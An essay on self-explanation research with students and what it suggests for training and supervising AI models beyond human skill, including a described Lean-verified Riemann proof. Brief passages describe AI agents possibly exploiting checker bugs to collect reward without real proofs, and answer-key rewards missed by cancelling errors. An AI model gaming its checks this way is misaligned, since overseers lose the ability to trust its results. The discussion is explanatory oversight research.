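# Self-explanation, worked examples and the supervision of AI models beyond human skill

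## Human demonstrations, self-explanation and models beyond human skill

Two physics students are studying a solved problem that works out, line by line, the friction force on a block resting on a ramp. One student copies the solution into a notebook, while the other asks why each line follows and realizes that friction must exactly cancel the part of the weight that pulls along the slope, because the block isn't moving. The solution doesn't state this. Educational psychologists call a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution a worked example. The second student has produced a self-explanation, an explanation that learners produce for themselves while studying and that adds inferences the material doesn't state. Self-explanations are distinct from a teacher's explanations, and Modrek and Lombrozo (2024), in *Allow Me to Explain*, asked students about the two separately.

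Companies that train language models face a similar choice. They can train a model to imitate solutions that people wrote, or have it work out its own and reinforce the correct ones. When people are better at the task than the model, it makes sense for the model to learn from their solutions. In parts of mathematics, people are no longer better, so it is less clear what a model can still learn from human solutions, or who would correct its own. Decades of research on human learners bear on this problem but leave a large gap, because in a classroom somebody knows the right answer.

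### Learning from solutions and learning from attempts

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they view it as a probability distribution over the texts it may produce.

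To solve 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. The reasoning text before the answer is the chain of thought. If, to keep the numbers small, this text has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A person might take a shortcut, calculating that 17 × 25 is 425 and subtracting 17 to get 408. Suppose this text also has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.9 but gives the one that begins the move to 25 only 0.001. The whole text then has a probability of about 0.0004, some 900 times lower. Both solutions are correct, but only the first is in-distribution for this model, which means reasonably probable under its current policy. There is no sharp cut-off, and further training can make the shortcut probable enough to be in-distribution too.

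Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to raise the probability it gives to target texts. A target solution written by a human is called a demonstration, as are human solutions or actions shown to a model in its prompt. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, the sum of −ln *p* over the target's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. A token at 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and a token at 0.001 adds 6.91. The familiar solution, with ten tokens at 0.9, therefore has a loss of 1.05. The shortcut, with nine tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.001, has a loss of 7.86. Most of that loss comes from the one unlikely token, so training adjusts the model most strongly where the human solution differs from what the model would have written.

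The loss is the same whether that departure is an insight the model lacked or a habit of phrasing. The procedure doesn't check the arithmetic either, so all of the correction comes from the person who wrote the solution. If that person had written 418 by mistake, training would have made 418 more probable.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no human solution. The model writes several attempts, an automatic check identifies the correct ones, and training makes those more probable. For example, suppose the model tries 17 × 24 eight times and reaches 408 twice. A common version of the method gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, then subtracts the group's average, here 0.25. The correct attempts score +0.75, while the wrong ones score −0.25 and become less probable. Because the model wrote all eight attempts itself, they start out close to what it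 already tends to write. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

How often that happens depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If attempts are independent and each has a 25% chance of success, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. If each has a 1% chance, pass@8 is only about 0.08, but pass@100 is about 0.63. Sampling more can therefore turn up a rare success, provided there is a way to identify which attempt succeeded.

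The check usually compares only the final answer with an answer key, so it can miss errors that anyone reading the steps would object to. When multiplying 17 by 24, a model could write that 17 × 20 is 350 and 17 × 4 is 58, add them to get the correct answer, 408, and receive the full reward because the two errors cancel.

Studies of human learners use a different measure, the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. It is written *d* or *g*, and *g* includes a correction for small samples. If one class averages 70 on a test, another averages 65, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average student in the first class outscores about 69% of the second.

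### Three thresholds

"Beyond human skill" can mean that people are unable to do at least one of three things: write the solution, follow its steps, or tell whether the result is right. Most adults can do all three for 17 × 24. Nobody can factor a typical 200-digit product of two primes by hand, but checking two proposed factors by multiplying them is routine, so people can sometimes judge a solution they couldn't have written. They may also be able to follow a solution without being able to judge it. A plan for reforming a pension system, for example, may be clear in every sentence even though no reader can tell whether it would work.

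If people cannot write solutions, they cannot provide demonstrations for training. If they cannot follow a model's steps, they cannot point out which one went wrong. If they cannot judge the result, any reward has to come from something other than a person.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A case from November 2026 shows how far apart the thresholds can be. The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, is the claim that every point where the zeta function equals zero has real part ½, apart from the negative even numbers. The zeta function governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model, Claude. No one had proved the hypothesis in more than 160 years, so the problem was past the writing threshold by any ordinary standard. Alpöge helped to cross that threshold by guiding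 the work, though he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026).

The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and came with no paper for people to read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days just to read every line. An independent checker accepted the full proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared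 mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the result. The certificate rests on four findings: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accept the proof.

So people knew within a day that the proof was correct, but they did not yet understand it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A result on the Euler equations of fluid flow came first, with a proof that people could read. A result on the related Navier–Stokes equations came second, with a paper that was readable but needed more work, and the Riemann proof came last. All three had Lean versions, so they differed in how much of the argument people could follow. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Kevin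 Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

That could change fairly quickly. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that it passed every check (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, but it still reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright, and it takes some inputs from the Lean code.

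On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another attempt on the same problem, a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Although a person had written the proof and experts could read it, months of expert reading had not settled whether it was right.

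### What people still had to judge

A proof checker establishes that a proof proves its formal statement, but a person must still decide whether that statement means what mathematicians mean. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. The lines compile, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and the two sides are equal when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0.

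This human share was small for the Riemann proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the text a person has to read, clause by clause. For instance, without the clause that excludes the negative even numbers, the statement fails at −2, where the zeta function is zero. Readers have much more to check for other results. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions describing its most irregular cases. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

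An explanation that accompanies a checked proof needs to be checked separately. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. A reader who trusted the written proof because the Lean proof had passed would have been relying on an argument that Lean had not checked.

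### The two jobs of oversight

Overseeing an AI model involves supplying its training signal and checking its work. A demonstration only supplies a training signal, while an answer key can do both, as a reward during training and as a grade afterwards. Lean checked the Riemann proof after it was finished. It could also supply a reward during training, since it accepts or rejects any proof a model submits, but a verdict on a whole proof carries much less information than a teacher's comment on one bad step.

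Using one checker for both jobs is risky because a model might earn reward by exploiting a fault in the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's core checking program and other checkers during 2026, and a worry that AI agents would use such bugs to avoid doing the proof. Breitner had seen no agent try this without being asked to. The response was to build checkers that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ran two of these on the Riemann proof.

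Most work has no such checker. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, frames the general problem as answering yes-or-no questions without access to the true answer, such as whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Leike expects human demonstrations to carry a model to a certain level and human evaluation to carry it further, because evaluating is easier than generating. That seems right, but an easier task can still be too hard, as Masullo's draft shows. Leike concedes that paying for better experts stops working when there are none left to hire. One partial substitute is to plant a flaw in an answer, so that the altered version is very probably worse than the original even if nobody knows how good the original was, but it is difficult to make planted flaws resemble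 natural ones.

### Which findings should carry over

Students who explain worked examples to themselves often learn more than students who only study them. If the same is true of AI models, a model should gain more from training on its own explanation of a solution than on the solution as a person wrote it. If that advantage disappeared once both versions gave the model the same answers and the same amount of practice, that would be evidence against the effect in models, because the explaining itself would have added nothing.

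Expertise reversal is the finding that guidance which helps beginners helps advanced learners less or even harms their learning. If the same holds for AI models, human demonstrations should help weak models, then help less as models improve, and eventually do damage. Strong models that kept gaining as much as weak ones would contradict this prediction. Demonstrations that harmed models at every skill level would also contradict it, since that would suggest a clash between human text and the model's policy that has little to do with expertise.

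There are reasons for doubt even before any experiment. A student can skim a familiar line, whereas supervised fine-tuning normally trains the model on every token of the target. An explanation by a model or a student can also contain a rationalization shortcut, an easily missed step that reaches a known result without deriving it. For example, a model that already has the answer 408 might write that 17 × 24 is a little over 400 and that a small adjustment gives 408.

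The teacher's role may be the hardest part to reproduce when training AI models. If self-explanation helps only when someone can confirm the answer, the finding applies only to models whose results people or programs can still judge. For models beyond that point, corrections would have to come from another source, perhaps labels from a weaker model, as in weak-to-strong training, and those labels will sometimes be wrong.

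## Students who explain worked examples to themselves

Research on self-explanation grew out of a study with eight participants. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked why some students can solve new problems after reading a few worked examples while others can't. They advertised on a university campus for people who had never taken college physics and paid them to learn mechanics from a standard textbook. Each participant spent between 8 and 29 hours on the work over several weeks.

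The participants first read the background chapters and the prose of the chapter on forces. The experimenters marked their answers to questions on each chapter and had them redo wrong ones until they were right. Each participant then studied three worked examples, about a block hanging from strings, a block on a ramp and a pulley, and said aloud after each line what they understood. Finally, they solved 12 problems resembling the examples and 7 harder ones from the end of the chapter, without feedback.

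Textbook examples leave a lot out. In one, three strings meet at a knot and hold up a block, and the solution treats the knot as "the body" without explanation. The knot is chosen because all three strings pull on it, and since it isn't moving, the three forces must add up to zero. A reader who misses this can follow the trigonometry and still be lost when the next problem has a balloon pulling upward on three ropes.

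Chi and colleagues afterwards compared the four participants who had solved the most problems (82% on average) with the four who had solved the fewest (46%). While studying, the better solvers gave 15.9 explanations of the physics per example and the weaker solvers 4.3. Nearly all of the better solvers' explanations gave a reason, a consequence or a purpose for a step, whereas about a third of the weaker solvers' explanations only described the diagram. Both groups said about the same amount while solving problems, so the better solvers weren't simply more talkative.

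The better solvers also noticed their confusion more often, saying 9.3 times per example that they didn't understand something, compared with 1.1 times for the weaker solvers. Three of the four better solvers stopped at the line about the knot, and none of the weaker ones did. Noticing a problem usually led to an explanation, so the weaker solvers rarely began explaining, even though they had more to be confused about.

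The two groups knew about the same amount when they started the examples. Chi and colleagues divided Newton's three laws into 12 components and counted how many each participant could state after reading the prose. Both groups averaged 5.5. While explaining the examples, the better solvers stated three more components on average, such as that the second law concerns *all* the forces on a body. The weaker solvers added almost none. When they later got stuck on a problem, they reread about 13 lines of an example at a time, apparently looking for something to copy.

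These results come from four people per group, and several of the differences, including the one in noticed confusion, pass the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test. The better solvers also spent longer on each example, 13 minutes compared with 7.4. One of them explained little while studying and did most of the explaining later, while solving problems. More importantly, nobody was assigned to explain, so general ability or interest in physics could have produced both the explanations and the scores.

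### Asking students to explain

To test whether explaining causes learning, researchers have to prompt explanations from students who might not have given them on their own. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system. The passage was ordinary textbook prose, so the study did not test worked examples. Fourteen students explained each sentence after reading it, and at 22 points an experimenter also asked them what some part of the system was for. The other ten read the passage twice.

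Scores in the prompted group rose by 32 percentage points from the first test to the last, compared with 22 points in the control group. On the harder questions, the prompted group gained 22.6 points and the control group 12.5. One of these questions asked why a hole in the septum, the wall between the two sides of the heart, would make the body distribute oxygen less efficiently. The passage never states what the septum is for, so students had to work that out.

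The researchers also reconstructed each student's picture of how blood flows. The correct picture is a double loop, in which blood goes from the heart to the lungs, back to the heart, out to the body and back again. Eight of the 14 prompted students ended with the full double loop. In the control group, one student had it from the start, and two of the other nine learned it. All four of the prompted students who explained most ended with it, compared with one of four who explained little.

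Prompting seems to have worked, but the prompted students also studied for much longer. They spent an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes on the passage, compared with 1 hour and 6 minutes for the control students, even though the researchers had added the second reading to bring the times closer together. Asking students what a part is for may also have helped by hinting that its purpose matters. However, some control students may have explained the passage to themselves silently, which would have made the measured benefit too small. Two of them drew about 20 diagrams each, and in the prompted group only heavy explainers drew that many.

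### How explaining could help

One proposed mechanism is that explaining fills gaps in the text. A student notices that a statement leaves something out, infers it from other knowledge and remembers the inference along with the statement. One eighth-grader read that the septum divides the heart into two sides and added that it does this "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", comparing it to a wall. The passage hadn't stated this purpose, and the student inferred it from everyday knowledge about walls. VanLehn, Jones and Chi found that the physics textbook from the 1989 study presented only 50–60% of the rules that students needed for its problems.

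Bisra (2020) points out in *Inducing self-explanation* that a gap can lie in the text or in the learner's knowledge. A passage that is complete for one reader may seem to skip a step to another who doesn't know a definition. An author can fix a badly written text but can't know in advance what each reader will be missing.

Explaining may also connect the steps of a solution to general principles. Chi and Bassok (1988), in *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations*, describe a weak solver who had to find the mass of a block. The student remembered that force equals mass times acceleration and tried to rearrange the formula to get the mass. But the force in that formula is the net force, so the student first had to find every force on the block, including ones the problem didn't mention. Someone who explains the hanging-block example can work from the principle in stages. The knot is at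 rest, so its acceleration is zero. The net force on it is therefore also zero, so the three pulls must cancel. The learner then has a rule that includes the condition for using it and also works for the balloon: if a body is at rest, find all the forces on it and set their sum to zero.

In *The Content of Self-Explanations*, Chi and VanLehn looked again at the physics students and concluded that explaining the example lines gave students new general knowledge, which helped complete their understanding of the principles. Knowing the usual procedure was not enough. A student in Chi and Bassok's pilot study often said that the next step was to draw a force diagram but could not make progress, presumably because drawing one requires knowing which forces to include.

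By Bisra's account, the more successful learners in Alexander Renkl's 1997 study of worked examples tended to explain in one of two ways. Some predicted the next step of the solution before reading it. Others identified the solution's overall goal and what each part contributed to it. With a block on a ramp, the first kind of learner might work out the friction force and then check it against the next line. The second might say that the solution splits the weight into two components because only the one along the slope acts against friction. Most learners explained only superficially. Like the 1989 study, this one found that good explaining and good results go together but didn't show that one causes the other. Predicting is still attractive because learners can check each prediction immediately by reading the next line.

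Finally, explaining can expose a mistake in what the learner already believes. One of the eighth-graders started out thinking that blood goes from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. After reading that it returns to the left atrium, the student explained that "the blood has to go back to the heart" before going anywhere else. Having to put the sentence into words exposed the conflict with the earlier belief, and the student corrected it.

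Chi and colleagues think small, partial explanations are especially likely to produce such collisions. As a contrast, they describe a child whom the researcher Marlene Scardamalia had asked how a cut heals. The child first repeated the textbook's account, in which platelets form a scab. When asked for a personal theory, the child said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. Each account was complete in itself, so the child could keep both without comparing them.

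About a quarter of the explanations in both studies were wrong, but this didn't seem to harm learning. Chi and colleagues tentatively suggest that this was because the textbook was correct, so a student who had explained something wrongly would sooner or later read a sentence that conflicted with the explanation. If they are right, explaining a text to oneself might be much less safe when the text contains errors.

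### The average effect

A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and four colleagues combines 69 effect sizes from 64 reports, covering 5,917 participants. Each effect size compares learners prompted or told to explain with learners given no such instruction. To isolate the effect of explaining, the team left out studies that combined it with another study technique or with feedback. The average effect was *g* = 0.55, which means that a typical student in the explaining groups outscored about 71% of the comparison students.

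The average hides a good deal of variation, some of which appears in the table.

| Studies included | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| **Comparison group received** | | | |
| No extra explanation | 41 | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Supplied explanations | 6 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.53 |
| Another study technique | 7 | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.48 |
| **Task** | | | |
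| Studying text | 14 | 0.79 | 0.49 to 1.09 |
| Solving problems | 20 | 0.48 | 0.29 to 0.66 |
| Studying worked examples | 8 | 0.36 | 0.11 to 0.62 |
| **Study time** | | | |
| Longer for the explaining group | 16 | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.96 |
| Equal | 5 | 0.41 | 0.17 to 0.65 |
| Not reported | 47 | 0.51 | 0.40 to 0.62 |

The effect for worked examples is smaller than the headline figure of 0.55, though the differences between tasks could be chance. Predictions about learners who explain worked solutions should probably start nearer 0.36 than 0.55. The effect depends more clearly on the comparison group. It appears largest when the comparison learners do nothing extra, and roughly half as large when they are also given something to work with.

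The effect also varied somewhat with the kind of prompt. Prompts to define or elaborate a concept had an average effect of 0.87, and prompts to justify a choice 0.42. Prompts about the learner's own planning or performance averaged 0.19 across three studies, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the one experiment where people were asked to predict the next step and say why, much as Renkl's successful learners had done, the effect was 1.37. That experiment had only 62 participants, so its result is a reason to run more experiments but not a reliable estimate.

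General prompts, such as a request to explain the last paragraph, did slightly better in the meta-analysis than prompts about a specific piece of content, but again the difference could be due to chance. Bisra then ran an online experiment in which 126 people read short passages. Those who received general prompts scored higher on short-answer comprehension questions than those who received specific prompts or none, although all the groups recalled about the same amount. Perhaps general prompts helped more because readers could look for gaps in their own understanding instead of addressing one the prompt's writer had in mind.

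### Producing an explanation or receiving one

A student who explains an example ends up with more information than the example contained. That extra information might account for the whole benefit of explaining, in which case it wouldn't matter who produced it. Robert Hausmann and Kurt VanLehn called this the coverage hypothesis. It predicts that students who read a good explanation will learn as much as students who come up with one, and presumably more if their own explanation would have been wrong. LearnLab's project page on the same comparison, *Does learning from examples improved tutored problem solving?*, makes a similar prediction that underprepared students, who find explaining too difficult, should learn more from explanations they are given.

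The individual experiments that Bisra reviews had conflicting results. De Koning and colleagues found that learners did equally well on retention and transfer whether they produced their own explanations or were given them, but that supplied explanations were better for drawing inferences. Kwon and colleagues found that students who wrote full explanations learned more than students who filled in small gaps in supplied ones. In an experiment by Cho and Jonassen, supplied explanations worked as well as the students' own, but students did best when they wrote an explanation and then compared it with a supplied one.

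Across the six effect sizes that directly compare producing explanations with receiving them, learners who produced them did better by 0.35. This is evidence against the strict form of the coverage hypothesis, but it doesn't show that producing an explanation is what helps, because the two groups differed in other ways. A student's own explanation can address the exact point where that student got stuck, while a supplied one is written for an average reader. Writing an explanation also usually takes longer than reading one. A stricter experiment would give each student in the receiving group the explanations that a student in the producing group had written, and as much time to study them as that student spent writing them. Any remaining advantage would have to come from producing the explanation or from its fit to the person who produced it.

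### Equal study time

Students who explain usually spend longer on the material, and most of the studies in the meta-analysis don't report how much longer. In the five comparisons where both groups took about equally long, explaining still helped, with an effect size of 0.41. But the benefit depends heavily on what the other group does with its time. In a study of elementary-school mathematics, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson gave one comparison group additional problems to solve while the others explained. The two groups differed little across several types of problem and several measures of learning. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Matthews and Rittle-Johnson in which the advantage of explaining also disappeared once the control group practiced more in the same total time.

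So explaining a worked example seems to help students more than moving on, but not clearly more than solving more problems. Which helps more may depend on the subject. Extra practice probably compares well with explaining in arithmetic, where many problems call for the same procedure, and less well in a topic like the circulatory system, where the hard part is understanding how the parts fit together.

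In a separate meta-analysis limited to mathematics, Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017) found that prompting students to explain had a small to moderate effect. Despite the number of studies, there was little evidence from classrooms or from tests given after a delay, so a benefit measured at the end of a laboratory session may not last until the exam.

### Feedback on explanations

Students received no feedback on the quality of their explanations in either of the two experiments where the advantage disappeared, so explaining might still be worth the time when someone corrects the explanations. The older evidence weakly suggests this. In the meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.59 in studies where researchers prompted students again after an inadequate explanation, and 0.41 in studies where nobody checked that students were really explaining. The difference could be due to chance.

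Chen and colleagues tested the idea by recruiting 92 people online to practice calculus for 60 minutes. Everyone learned immediately whether each answer was right and kept trying until it was. One group then went on to the next problem. Another chose an explanation for the answer from a menu of three. The last group wrote an explanation in their own words, and a language model graded it and commented on it. If their first two attempts were unsuccessful, the model showed them a good explanation.

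Writing and revising explanations took up most of the hour, so the people who wrote them finished 16.9 problems on average, while those who only practiced finished 58.9. But the two groups improved by almost the same amount on the final test, 9.3 and 9.4 percentage points, so explaining with feedback did as well as practicing on about three and a half times as many problems. The menu group finished 43.8 problems and improved by 5.9 points, which was not reliably different from the others.

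The writers did have an advantage on one kind of new problem. Students had to say whether a function had a slope at a certain point, and the right answer was that they didn't have enough information to decide. The writers' explanations of their answers scored 11.9 points higher than the practice group's, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 22.6. The writers also picked the right answer somewhat more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

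The writers may have given better explanations because they understood the calculus better, or because they had learned what the grader scored highly. They had just spent an hour learning what the language model accepted, and the same model, with the same grading instructions, scored their explanations on the test. Its grades agreed fairly well with the joint judgment of two people (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but that was on explanations from an earlier pilot study. Chen's *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* adds that the writers spent about 21 minutes on the final test, compared with about 15 for the practice group, and wrote in more detail. It describes the result as better transfer, meaning use of the knowledge on new kinds of problem. The joint paper interprets the result more cautiously, and the data support that interpretation.

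The experiment also had no group that received the same amount of feedback without writing explanations, so the feedback alone could have produced the advantage. Chen plans experiments that separate the effects of the score, the hint and the full explanation. Another of Chen's studies gives some reason to doubt that commenting on students' own reasoning is enough. In a university mathematics course with 148 students, using a tool that reviewed students' proofs was not associated with their exam scores. That study was observational, though, and struggling students may have used the tool more.

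### A prediction for models

The evidence from human learners moderately supports the idea that people learn more from explanations they produce than from ones they receive. If the same is true of AI models, a model should learn more from explanations it generates than from the same content supplied to it, provided that someone or something checks the quality of what it generates.

A language model can't be tested in quite the same way as students, who may learn while they explain. Its parameters change only if someone trains it on the explanation after it is written. A fair test would start with two identical copies of a model and a set of solved problems. The model explains each solution, and a checker discards explanations with wrong steps. One copy trains on the remaining explanations. The other trains on explanations from a person or a different model that cover the same steps for the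 same problems. Both copies see the same answers and get the same amount of training, and then both try new problems.

The check has to cover the steps as well as the answer, because an answer key would miss mistakes that cancel out. For the students, much of this checking relied on a correct textbook or a grader with a good explanation to refer to. Where nobody can judge the steps, the findings on people give no reason to expect a benefit.

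The prediction fails if the two copies do equally well, because the content would then explain the whole gain, as expected under the coverage hypothesis. If the copy trained on its own explanations does better, the prediction survives, but explaining may not be the cause. A model's own wording is already probable under its policy, which may make it easier to learn from. Having another model reword the explanations, while keeping every step, would help to separate this effect from the effect of explaining.

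## Children who explain an answer they are told is right

Students who explain a textbook example are nearly always explaining something correct, while students who explain their own answer may be justifying a mistake. In 1995 the developmental psychologist Robert Siegler published an experiment that compared the two situations, using five-year-olds and a task that children of that age usually get wrong.

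The task tests number conservation, the understanding that moving objects around doesn't change how many there are. For example, an experimenter lays out two matching rows of six buttons, then spreads one row out and asks whether the rows still have the same number. Children between about two and seven typically say no, according to JoVE, a publisher of science videos. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought these children concentrate on what has changed and overlook what has stayed the same.

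All the children in Siegler's experiment tried to solve each problem and received feedback on their answer. One group did nothing more. A second group also explained their own answers before hearing whether they were right. A third group explained the experimenter's correct answer after trying the problem. On new kinds of problem, the children who had explained the correct answers solved substantially more than those who had explained their own. Children who explained their own answers did no better than those who only received feedback.

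So it mattered which answer the children explained. Their own answers were often wrong, and a child who says that the longer row has more buttons "because it goes further" is practicing a bad argument. To explain why the rows are still equal, the child needs a different argument, perhaps that nobody added or removed a button.

Only one of the two explaining groups explained before the feedback, and this difference in timing may also matter. In experiments that Johnson and Mayer published in 2010, learners knew whether each of their answers was right before they explained it, and they did benefit from explaining. Critics of Piaget's task also argue that children may change their answer because an adult who repeats a question seems to want a different one. This can't easily account for Siegler's result, because all three groups faced the same task and got feedback. However, explaining the experimenter's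 answer may have helped children understand what the question was about.

Other experiments suggest the same. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) describe a study of addition in which kindergarteners watched an expert solve a problem, and explaining the expert's solution helped them more than explaining their own. But Gagné and Smith found in 1962 that high-school boys who gave a reason for each of their own moves on fairly easy problems later did better on harder ones. The boys usually solved the easy problems correctly, so they were mostly explaining good moves. Whether the answer learners explain is right seems to matter more than whose it is.

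### Explaining why a wrong answer is wrong

In later work, Siegler again included wrong answers, but this time he labelled them as wrong. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009) give 7 + 3 + 9 = 7 + __ as an example of the type of problem involved. The answer is 12, but a child who reads the equals sign as an instruction to add everything before it will write 19. According to LearnLab's *Corrective self-explanation*, Siegler found in 2002 that children learned more about mathematical equality when they explained incorrect answers as well as correct ones. A child can explain why 12 is right by pointing out that both sides come to 19, but to explain why 19 is wrong, the child has to notice that it would make the right side 26.

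Siegler and Zhe Chen found a similar result in 2008 with a task about objects displacing water. Children made a prediction and then saw what happened. Some explained only the actual outcome, while others also explained why a common wrong prediction was wrong. The children who explained both were best at applying what they had learned to new problems.

A likely reason is that children don't drop an old method when they learn a better one. Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, describes children who have mastered a faster and more accurate strategy but still sometimes use slower, less accurate ones. A child who explains why 12 is right might therefore still write 19 out of habit, but explaining why 19 is wrong gives the child a reason to stop.

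Rittle-Johnson (2006) found that explaining helped children remember a correct procedure and apply it to new problems, whether or not they had also received instruction. But the children who explained improved no more than the others on a separate measure of conceptual knowledge, so a child who explains a correct answer doesn't necessarily understand the equals sign better.

More recent evidence suggests that wrong examples help only a little on average. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared wrong examples with correct ones or with problem-solving. The average effect was *g* = 0.136, so a typical student who studied wrong examples would outscore about 55% of the comparison students.

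The benefit was larger when students had an explanation of the error, whether they produced it in response to a prompt or the teaching materials gave it to them, so these results don't show that students must explain the error themselves. They do suggest that students learn much less from seeing a mistake without an explanation. The meta-analysis also mixes two kinds of comparison, so it doesn't directly test Siegler's finding that students learn more from explaining both right and wrong answers than from explaining right ones alone.

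In 2025, Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer reviewed 40 studies of erroneous examples. According to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, they concluded that the benefit of such examples depends heavily on prompts and feedback, the complexity of the task and what the learner already knows. Prior knowledge matters because a beginner who can't yet follow the correct solution has little to compare the wrong one with.

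In all this research, somebody knew which answers were right. McEldoon and colleagues describe explanation prompts as asking learners to draw inferences from material known to be correct or incorrect. As Matthews and Rittle-Johnson note, learners rarely get feedback on the quality of their explanations. Learners still tend to learn more when they explain, though. A verified answer seems to provide much of the guidance a teacher would, as a correct textbook may have done for the students in Chi's studies.

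Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that people who get a test question wrong and receive no corrective feedback rarely give the right answer when they retake the test. *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning* (Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia, 2021) says that making errors can improve learning if corrective feedback follows.

### Rules with exceptions

Explaining can also do harm when every answer is correct. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013), 240 adults learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle's description included a unique color, a feature related to climate, such as "heavily insulated" or "used on safaris", and three irrelevant details. Participants sorted a vehicle, saw the correct category and then had seven seconds to study the vehicle. Half explained aloud why the vehicle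 might belong to that category, while the others said aloud whatever they were thinking.

For some participants, every Dax suited the cold and every Kez suited the heat. For the rest, two of the ten vehicles in each round broke this pattern. All participants could sort every vehicle correctly by memorizing the colors. They continued until they sorted all ten vehicles correctly or had completed 15 rounds.

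When the pattern had exceptions, the explainers took longer to learn the categories (*d* = 0.38), and 52% of them never managed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned slightly faster when the pattern was perfect, but that difference could be due to chance.

Tests after the learning phase help to show why. The explainers were better at classifying items by a climate feature alone and worse at classifying them by color alone. If explaining had just made people pay more attention, they should have improved on both. Williams and colleagues argue that people look for explanations that show how a case is an instance of something broader. "It's a Dax because it's built for the cold" sounds like an explanation, and "it's a Dax because it's blue" doesn't, even though color is the more reliable clue.

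They found the same problem when 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Each individual could be identified by name and picture, and age and personality each predicted giving either perfectly or with two exceptions. The control group expected to explain the behavior later but didn't explain it while studying. Explaining made no clear difference when the patterns were perfect, but it increased errors when they had exceptions (*d* = 0.54), especially on the exceptions themselves. This difference between the groups had appeared by the second of five rounds and remained in the last, despite repeated feedback.

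These artificial tasks were designed to make a tempting rule fail. In school mathematics, a good rule usually has no exceptions, so teachers often want students to look for broad patterns. English grammar is less regular. In experiments by Ruth Wylie and colleagues, adults learning English as a second language explained correct examples of its grammar. They became better at stating the general rule, but not at using it. Learners who are given the right answers may therefore not infer the right rule from them, so someone also has to test the rule on cases where it might fail.

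### Reasons in place of evidence

Kuhn and Katz found a different kind of harm in 2009. They asked students to predict the outcomes of an experiment with several variables, and had one group also explain why they thought each variable would or wouldn't affect the outcome. The predictions were often wrong. Afterwards, the students who had explained were worse at basing claims on evidence. They were more likely to defend a claim by describing how a cause might work, and to ignore data on whether the supposed cause and effect occurred together.

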